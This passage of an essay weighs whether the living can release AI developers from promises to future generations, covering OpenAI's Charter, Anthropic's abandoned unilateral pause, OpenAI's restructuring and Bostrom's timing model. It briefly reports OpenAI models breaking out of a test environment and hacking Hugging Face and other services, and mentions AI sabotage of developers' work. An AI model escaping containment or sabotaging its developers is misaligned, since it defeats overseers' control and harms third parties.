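Reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations would go further. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental groups elect these representatives. Ekeli objected that this would give members of those groups two votes and everyone else one, and had earlier suggested that all citizens elect the representatives, who might hold 5 per cent of the seats. Under either scheme living people would choose the representatives, who would therefore have no more authority from the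 unborn than any other legislator, even though their votes for a law that harmed later people would look more like consent than anything the Welsh commissioner can do.

### Whether guardians escape democratic control

The Israeli legislator's complaint is serious. Voters can remove a minister who makes bad decisions, but they may have no direct way to remove a guardian of the future, and the future people she speaks for can't remove her either. A guardian might also use posterity as an excuse to impose her own opinions. Thompson admits that a commission of experts would lack democratic legitimacy because its members would be both unaccountable and unlike the ordinary people they represent.

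He suggests two remedies. One is to replace the experts with a citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen more or less at random. British Columbia used one to consider electoral reform, and by most accounts its members learned the subject well and looked beyond their local interests. An assembly on Larkfield's system could work similarly. The other remedy is to limit the guardian's power. Thompson's trustees could temporarily stop a law that threatened later people's ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would have to review their challenge. Averchenkova and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the government must consider the advice and give public reasons if it rejects it.

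An office with only these powers is still under democratic control. The Knesset, for example, abolished its commissioner after a single term. The worry that such guardians are too powerful is therefore hard to reconcile with their record, although it would be reasonable if a constitution protected them from abolition. The public also seems to support such institutions. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States in which more than 75 per cent of people did.

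Giving a guardian the power to consent for later people would be much harder to defend than giving her only the power to object. The living can usually overrule her if she wrongly objects to Larkfield's system, but if she wrongly agrees, and her agreement counts as a release, the people who could complain of her mistake will probably be born after her death.

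## What AI developers have promised and how the promises have changed

Larkfield is invented, but two real companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have made similar promises. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a rival model, Claude. Both say they are building AI for the good of humanity, and both have told the public how they would hold back if the work became too dangerous. Some of these commitments have changed since October 2025. The attorney general of Delaware came closest of any official to representing humanity in these changes, and the public did not vote on them.

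### Three commitments

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to act for someone else's good. OpenAI also promised to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI also worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is an odd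 thing for a company to promise, since it means helping a competitor succeed.

Anthropic's broadest commitment is in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the versions and found that the 2021 text gave the company's purpose as developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this gives the directors legal latitude. It therefore settles very little about what they must do in a particular case.

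The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 19 September 2023, was much more specific. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" (the training of larger and more capable models), or to delay releases, whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe enough for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and pointed out that the company was acting unilaterally. The promise lasted through several revisions, and the version that took effect in May 2025 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

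### Who gains from each promise

The companies have also made promises that have much nearer aims and protect different people. For example, OpenAI agreed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep taking measures to reduce the risks AI poses to teenagers.

| Aim | Example | Who has most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe | Anthropic's 2023 pause, OpenAI's pledge to help a safer rival | The living, and everyone who would come after them |
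| Avoiding a permanent concentration of power | OpenAI's promise about uses that unduly concentrate power | Mostly later people |
| Sharing the gains | OpenAI's promise of benefits for all | The living at first |
| Protecting today's users | OpenAI's agreement to reduce risks to teenagers | The living |

Future generations have the clearest stake in the second aim. If a small group used AI to set up a government that nobody could overthrow, and it lasted 300 years, most of its subjects would be born into it, because everyone alive at the start would be dead after little more than a century. But OpenAI promised only to avoid "unduly" concentrating power, and that promise also covers a monopoly that breaks up after ten years and harms mainly the living.

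For catastrophes, whether a present generation may waive its obligations to future ones depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Extinction would kill about eight billion living people and leave nobody to hold a claim, while a disaster with survivors would also harm their descendants. Anthropic's policy covers both, since the company now defines catastrophic risk to include threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

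People alive today have more to gain from faster AI development than future generations do, since someone born in 2150 will have a new cancer drug whether or not caution delays it by ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that he started out as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected him and his family. It isn't selfish of him to want those treatments soon, but the people who want them soon are largely not the ones who would live longest with an irreversible mistake.

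On the contrary view, these are mostly promises to the living. OpenAI's Charter never mentions future generations, and its section headed "Long-term safety" is about the race to build AGI, not distant centuries. The dangers may also be close. A pause that prevented a biological attack in 2028 would be worth having even if no more children were born. The companies also had a living audience in mind. Amodei says that when recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Recruits, customers and governments may be in the position of the brother who was promised that his sister would be paid £100.

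This view is probably right about who received the promises, but less convincing about who benefits. A promise worth making for the sake of the living can also protect many more people later. Anthropic added "long term" to its purpose, and it says it worries about AI systems sabotaging their developers' work in ways that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. So later people are plausibly the main beneficiaries, by number, of the promises to avoid irreversible harm, although that doesn't mean the companies made the promises to them.

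### OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have stopped its nonprofit from overseeing its for-profit business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent about a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object.

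They attached conditions, which appear in the California agreement and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the 2018 Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out that mission.
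- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

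Some of these conditions could lapse. The nonprofit keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

The two attorneys general agreed not to stop OpenAI from changing its structure, but neither presented this as releasing OpenAI from anything. Jennings said the terms would reinforce the guardrails around the technology. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. His agreement with OpenAI ends by stating that the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none".

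Jennings's office claimed to represent humanity, explaining that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". It did not say whether this included people not yet born. Bonta signed only for the People of the State of California. Jennings's claim was a large one for an official who answers to the voters of a state with about a million residents, but she made it in order to supervise a charity, much as a guardian might go to court to protect a child's money.

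Critics doubted that the conditions would achieve much. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's control was illusory because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. A year later, campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, and one of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined about six weeks before the deadline.

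The critics also complained that OpenAI had dropped safety from its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the wording in the nonprofit's yearly filings and found that the 2024 version reduced several sentences to one about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the loss of the word "safely" with the restructuring. But the California agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office summarised that mission as including the safe development of AGI. The shorter filing may therefore have changed only how OpenAI describes its duty.

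### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its purpose, and no one else has to agree.

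Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and the company hopes to advance them but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company has also begun to publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

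Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first, it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

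Anthropic's main reason is that a lone pause might make the world less safe. Suppose four companies have similar models and the most careful one stops for a year. The other three carry on and take its customers, while its safety researchers are left studying last year's models. By the end of the year, less careful people have built the same dangerous systems. Anthropic wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

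Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

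Anthropic could have hidden the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It considered doing so but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing the promise was at least more honest.

If Anthropic is right about a lone pause, future generations had little reason to want the promise kept. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Anthropic accepts this, calls it a collective action problem and says the best answer is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Its argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't influence the others much, yet in the same announcement it takes credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Perhaps they would have copied a pause too, though writing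 a framework is much easier than stopping.

Anthropic presented the change as an amendment to a policy that it said had always been a "living document". It suggested that keeping the promise could hurt the people it was meant to protect, which sounds like a case for override. It also argued that the international cooperation it had hoped for in 2023 never came, which sounds like a case for expiry. But it didn't say that an existing duty had been outweighed or had run out, and it didn't ask anybody for a release. It argued from the perspective of society and "the world at large", without claiming to speak for people born later.

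By the end of May, Anthropic had made three further, smaller revisions (Anthropic, 2026), none of which restored the promise of 2023. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do whether or not it has promised anything. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

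### OpenAI's new principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safer project and help it. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is weaker than the pledge because it is an expectation, not a commitment, and it has no trigger. The Charter suggested one, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

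Altman doesn't mention the old pledge or explain why he left it out. He says in general that principles may need to change because nobody can predict how AI will develop, and OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns. He recalls that the company was once nervous about releasing its GPT-2 model, a worry that now looks misplaced. He also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change, which makes his silence about the pledge harder to understand.

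Altman leaves out two arguments for dropping the pledge. If two leading companies joined forces near the goal, they would hold a great deal of power between them, and he wants to resist the concentration of power. It would also be hard to agree on which rival counted as safety-conscious and how close it was to the goal. A company could still state these problems openly and replace the pledge with something workable.

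The Charter, including the pledge, remained on OpenAI's website. The California agreement requires the new company to publish it, and Jennings's office said the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Yet when OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that the five new principles guide its work. California secured 21 days' notice of changes to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation (its legal charter), but this doesn't clearly cover edits to the 2018 Charter, which is a separate document.

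OpenAI published a second set of principles and left the first in place, and nobody presented this change as a release, an amendment, an override or an expiry. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift in focus since 2018 towards social and economic questions, such as who benefits from automation. Altman says key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not only through AI labs, but he doesn't claim to speak for people born too late to take part in them.

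### Pauses without a promise to pause

Both companies have since held back for a while anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of one kind on hold for longer.

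On 30 November, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could grow if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The shares rose by about 7 per cent. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself.

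These delays show that a company can stop alone for a few weeks without disaster. They are weaker evidence about stopping for a year or two, which the 2023 policy might have required. Anthropic can also end its delay whenever it likes, because it hasn't promised to continue. Likewise, when Ruth waters Ismail's tomatoes without having promised to, he can't complain if she stops. Amodei still calls pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

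Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei's strategy of having a careful company lead so that its rivals copy its precautions. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's precautions are still far from adequate, so the benefit of rivals copying them doesn't justify encouraging those rivals to go faster. If he is right, the danger of pausing alone has to be weighed against the danger that a company creates by staying in front.

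OpenAI's position has moved closer to Anthropic's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". They want developers to follow shared rules and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), their reason is that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

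## Whether a vote or a government could release AI developers

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI's new principles omit its pledge to help a safer rival. Neither company asked anyone to release it, but the next one might. Larkfield asked the world's voters, though it could have asked an attorney general, a parliament or a citizens' assembly, or excused itself. Whoever grants the release acts as a proxy for people not yet born. The release should therefore benefit those people and leave them able to undo it, and the proxy should know enough to judge and have no interest that conflicts with theirs.

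Whether later people would benefit from the release, and whether they could undo it, depends on the system, no matter who decides. Nobody has shown that Larkfield's system is safe, so nobody can show that later people would gain from the release. If nobody can switch the system off, later people couldn't undo the release either. The possible proxies for later people differ in what they stand to gain, what they know and where their authority would come from.

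### The company and its regulators

Even a company with no money at stake couldn't release itself from its obligations, any more than Ruth could have excused herself from watering the tomatoes. The best argument for letting Larkfield decide is that it knows more about its system than anyone else. The obvious objection is its financial interest. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

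A company can, though, conclude that its promise no longer applies. Altman says OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as it gets more evidence. If Larkfield did this and the evidence was good, it would need no release, because it would only be reporting that the system had met the condition in its promise. But the same conflict of interest affects that report, so others have reason not to accept it even if Larkfield judged the evidence fairly.

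Altman has also defended taking some risks knowingly. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) quotes him contrasting OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails with Anthropic's and saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. People made a similar bargain with cars, but Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this one. Torres's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) likewise complains that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Getting that consent would settle what the companies owe to the living.

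An attorney general owns no part of the company and can hire experts to examine it, as Kathy Jennings of Delaware did when she reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. If Larkfield were a charity, an attorney general might be able to let it spend its money differently, much as English judges can change the terms of a family trust. But charity law gives nobody the power to waive later people's claim not to be harmed by a machine, because that claim isn't a charitable gift. An attorney general may also have reason to be lenient, for example if the company employs many of her voters.

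A regulator usually decides whether something meets a standard. A building inspector who passes a balcony certifies that it complies with the code, but if it falls, his signature doesn't cancel what the builder owes to the people underneath. If a regulator accepts Larkfield's evidence of safety and is right, the duty has expired, but if he is wrong, later people still have whatever claim they had before.

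### Legislatures and public opinion

A legislature can remove the promise from Larkfield's licence, and its authority over its own citizens is well established. But the United States, where several leading developers are based, has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Americans would get more than their share of the profits and jobs, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, with the president explaining that "whoever wins AI, wins". That reason has little to do with whether later people would gain. Trump could reply that later Americans will be glad their country won, but people born elsewhere might not be.

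American politicians disagree about this, but not along party lines. Stan (2026) reports in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight at an event in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

If Americans held a referendum now, the companies would probably lose. Hendrix compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. Voters who want to keep a restraint don't need authority from the unborn, because they aren't giving up anybody's claim. But opinions change, and a company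 that could offer a cure for Alzheimer's disease might well get Larkfield's 81 per cent.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would develop such AI safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

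The Statement does not mention people not yet born, and it leaves open which public has to agree and who would lift the ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll by the institute in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The poll covered only the United States, but the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the institute had asked humanity whether it was OK with the developers' plans, and that the developers never had.

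The ban would lift only when both conditions held, so public support alone, even in a referendum like Larkfield's, couldn't end it. If scientists agreed that the technology was safe and the public still objected, the ban would stay. The public buy-in condition therefore gives living people a veto. The scientific condition protects later people, provided that "safely" covers them too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says that it isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement resembles Larkfield's original promise with a public veto added. If developers met both conditions, any similar duty to later people would end without anyone waiving it.

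### A citizens' assembly for the world

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start by asking why the companies can't just agree to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call within hours, but each company fears that a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave is better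 off taking the hare.

A small difference in trust can decide whether a company slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies face this choice. Each gets 10 if all four slow down, 4 if it races, whatever the others do, and nothing if it slows down while another races. A company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all three rivals will. If it gives each rival an independent 70 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all three do is only 34 per cent, so it races. At 75 per cent each, the chance is 42 per cent, so it slows down.

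Landemore and Tang think that evaluators brought in by the companies to apply the companies' own thresholds can't provide this trust. The parties need a witness they all believe. If an assembly could help supply one, that would weaken Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause, which was that careless rivals would carry on. The assembly would be helping companies keep their commitments, so it wouldn't need the power to release companies from them.

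A citizens' assembly might still be the best of the four proxies if someone did ask it for a release. Few members drawn by lot would own AI shares, and they could spend months questioning experts. But Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are better suited to setting norms and reviewing legitimacy than to technical diagnosis, and whether Larkfield's system is safe is mostly a technical question. All the members would also be alive now, however carefully the organisers chose them, and many would want the cures.

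Landemore and Tang introduce their assembly as representing humanity, without saying at that point whether this includes people not yet born. A fuller plan that Landemore published in August, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, gives nobody the task of speaking for them. She would begin with a quick online consultation through services such as ChatGPT, which reach around a billion people. Participants would say what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and people born later have a large stake in the second question. People would then discuss the results online. Local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

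Landemore admits that the quick consultation would have limited legitimacy because participants might not be representative. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this without declaring those constitutions void. This answers the objection well for a villager without internet access, who could join in later. It works for the unborn only if they can make corrections too. Women won the vote and changed the laws, but people born after Larkfield builds its system could not reverse what the assembly allowed.

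The assembly's decisions would also have little legal force. Landemore expects the resulting global constitution for AI to bind the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would lose some of their reputation. Her assembly could make it more or less embarrassing for Larkfield to break its promise, but it couldn't cancel the licence condition.

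| Who would grant the release | What they stand to gain | What they can find out | Authority over later people's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Profits | More than anyone else about its system | None |
| A regulator or attorney general | Little directly, though voters may gain jobs | A good deal, with documents and hired experts | Perhaps over charitable gifts to them |
| A national legislature or referendum | Cures, jobs and a lead over other countries | Legislators can question experts, but most voters won't | Only over what later people can reverse |
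| A worldwide assembly | Cures | A good deal, with months of study | Only over what later people can reverse |

### A bet that suits the living

The conflict of interest doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or careless. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Maria expects to live another 20 years. Larkfield's system would give her a 10 per cent chance of 40 extra years, but there is a risk, q, that it would immediately kill everyone. If it doesn't, she can expect 20 + (0.1 × 40) = 24 years. Her overall expectation is therefore (1 − q) × 24 years, which is more than 20 if q is below one sixth, or about 17 per cent. So if Maria considers only the length of her own life, she should accept any risk of human extinction below one sixth.

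Someone with more years ahead of her has more to lose from the same offer.

| Years expected without the system | Years expected if the system is built and causes no disaster | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 44% |
| 20 | 24 | 17% |
| 60 | 64 | 6% |
| 80 | 84 | 5% |

A hypothetical person, Priya, will be born in 30 years and can expect to live for 80 years. If the only choice were between building the system now and never building it, she would accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent. But Larkfield could also wait, and in this example 30 years of testing would reduce the risk from 17 per cent to 1 per cent. Priya loses nothing by waiting, because she isn't alive yet and will have the same chance of extra years either way. She can expect about 70 years of life if Larkfield builds now and 83 if it waits. Maria will probably be dead in 30 years, so waiting would take away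 her chance of extra years. The two women could therefore reasonably disagree about waiting, even though they have the same facts.

If humanity went extinct, Priya would never exist, so she would have no complaint. A 30-year delay would also probably change who is born. The example therefore can't show that building the system now would violate her claim, but it does show how a trustee who wanted the people of that time to have long lives would differ from Maria. If the disaster left survivors, some later people would also live with the results of Maria's bet.

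Maria might vote against the system anyway, because she has a granddaughter or cares whether humanity continues. But the self-interested case for it doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles.

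### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, works out a much more detailed version of Maria's choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because people who refuse to play that game are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

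His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. It also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone will have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, building it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

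The result doesn't depend much on everyone getting the 1,400 years. If a successful system had only a one in ten chance of providing them, the limit would still be about 77 per cent. It depends more on the size of the gain. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Every year of safety research makes the launch less dangerous, but people die while they wait. In his basic model the best delay is

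t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (one in 40) and m₁ (one in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people alive today do best by launching immediately.

Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best delay is zero. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years, by which time the risk will be about 19 per cent. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 per cent is about two and a half years, by which time the risk will be about 3 per cent.

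He adds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting longer, as does valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. If life after a successful launch would also be much better, launching earlier is better. In a model with more stages, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

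Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into less scrupulous countries or creating a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should, so even the living have conflicting interests.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and so belongs to the group whose interests Bostrom counts. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

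Someone could also object to adding up life-years in this way. Bostrom notes that x can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. On his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would be worth it. Few people would accept that, even if a lottery chose the survivors.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deals less with what anyone owes to later people. In the formula, waiting is bad because living people die in the meantime, and nobody born in 2100 will have died while Larkfield waited. Bostrom cites an earlier paper of his showing that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce the risk to humanity's existence. In the forum version, he explains that he had planned to include that point of view but left it for later work "which might never get done".

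If his assumptions are right, the living have a powerful reason to want the system soon. That could help justify an override, but it also gives them a large personal stake in any release they grant on behalf of later people.

### The case for letting the living decide

Larkfield isn't the best advocate for the referendum, because it wants to sell the system. Someone with no stake in the company could argue as follows.

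Living people have to make the decision because the unborn can't. If every action that affected future people required their consent, the living couldn't close a coal mine or build a hospital. Holding the developers to their promise is also a decision, and it harms people, including those who will die of diseases that the AI system might have cured. It could harm later generations too, if the system would have prevented a pandemic that ended civilisation. The voters would also be risking their own lives, because a disaster would probably kill them first.

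The promise also came from a company that nobody elected. If such a promise could bind the whole world, any company could remove a question from politics by announcing a promise to future generations. Someone would have to say what future generations want, and the people most eager to do so may be the least trustworthy. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A worldwide vote would at least require such people to persuade everyone else.

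The living have to decide what to do, but that doesn't mean they can waive someone else's claim. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator has to choose between them. If the doctor chooses fairly, she does nothing wrong, but the patient who doesn't get the ventilator hasn't waived her claim to it.

Overriding a promise can be justified if keeping it would endanger people now or in the future. But Larkfield would have to show that its restraint was likely to cause more deaths than the system would, and the referendum is not evidence of that.

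Because the voters share the danger, they have a reason to be careful and are better judges than a government whose leaders have a bunker. But sharing the danger doesn't give them authority over the other people at risk. A captain who would go down with his ship still may not gamble with the passengers' lives. Maria shares the danger completely, and she would still accept a 17 per cent risk on her own account.

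A private company's promise can't bind a democracy, and the argument against the referendum doesn't imply that it can. Parliament may delete the promise from the licence and repeal any law that supports it. If Parliament ordered Larkfield to hand over its research to a public laboratory, the company could hardly refuse because of a promise to future generations. But lifting a legal restriction doesn't force Larkfield to build anything, and it leaves the moral duty in place. The public laboratory would also have to consider future generations, even if it had promised them nothing.

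The worry about rule by a few is the most serious, since people have often done terrible things for the sake of a glorious future. But under premise 4, nobody has the authority to waive later people's claims. That includes executives who are sure that posterity would want them to take the risk, since nobody appointed them to decide for it. Still, a government could use posterity as an excuse to ban harmless research or spy on scientists, and Bostrom thinks that enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. Anyone who restrains other people in the name of future generations should therefore have to answer to present-day courts and voters.

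### Changing the means, delaying and ending the duty

Larkfield might not need a full release. Suppose it promised that a particular laboratory in Geneva would test the system, but that laboratory has closed. If another can test it equally well, later people lose nothing. The living could approve the change by a vote or leave the decision to an official. They could also choose the cheaper of two equally strict tests.

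It is hard to decide whether a new means of protecting people works as well as the old one. Anthropic could describe its move from a unilateral pause to published safety goals as a change of means, arguing that a lone pause wouldn't have worked. But the goals would have to protect future people at least as well as the pause, and the company says they aren't hard commitments. A vote can't settle whether the goals protect people that well, just as it can't show that a system is safe.

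Postponing a duty may be acceptable when the duty is to do something. Suppose Larkfield had promised to start paying in 2030 into a fund for later victims. If a recession struck, voters could probably let it start in 2033 and add interest. The people who might need the fund would be about as well off, provided no accident happened before then. To cover that risk, the voters could require the company to buy insurance for the three years.

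Larkfield's actual promise is different, because it requires the company not to build the system until it has evidence that the system is safe. If the voters let it build now and prove safety later, they would in effect end this duty, not just postpone the proof. The proof had to come first because nobody could undo a mistake, and once the system is running, the proof can no longer protect anyone from the decision to build it.

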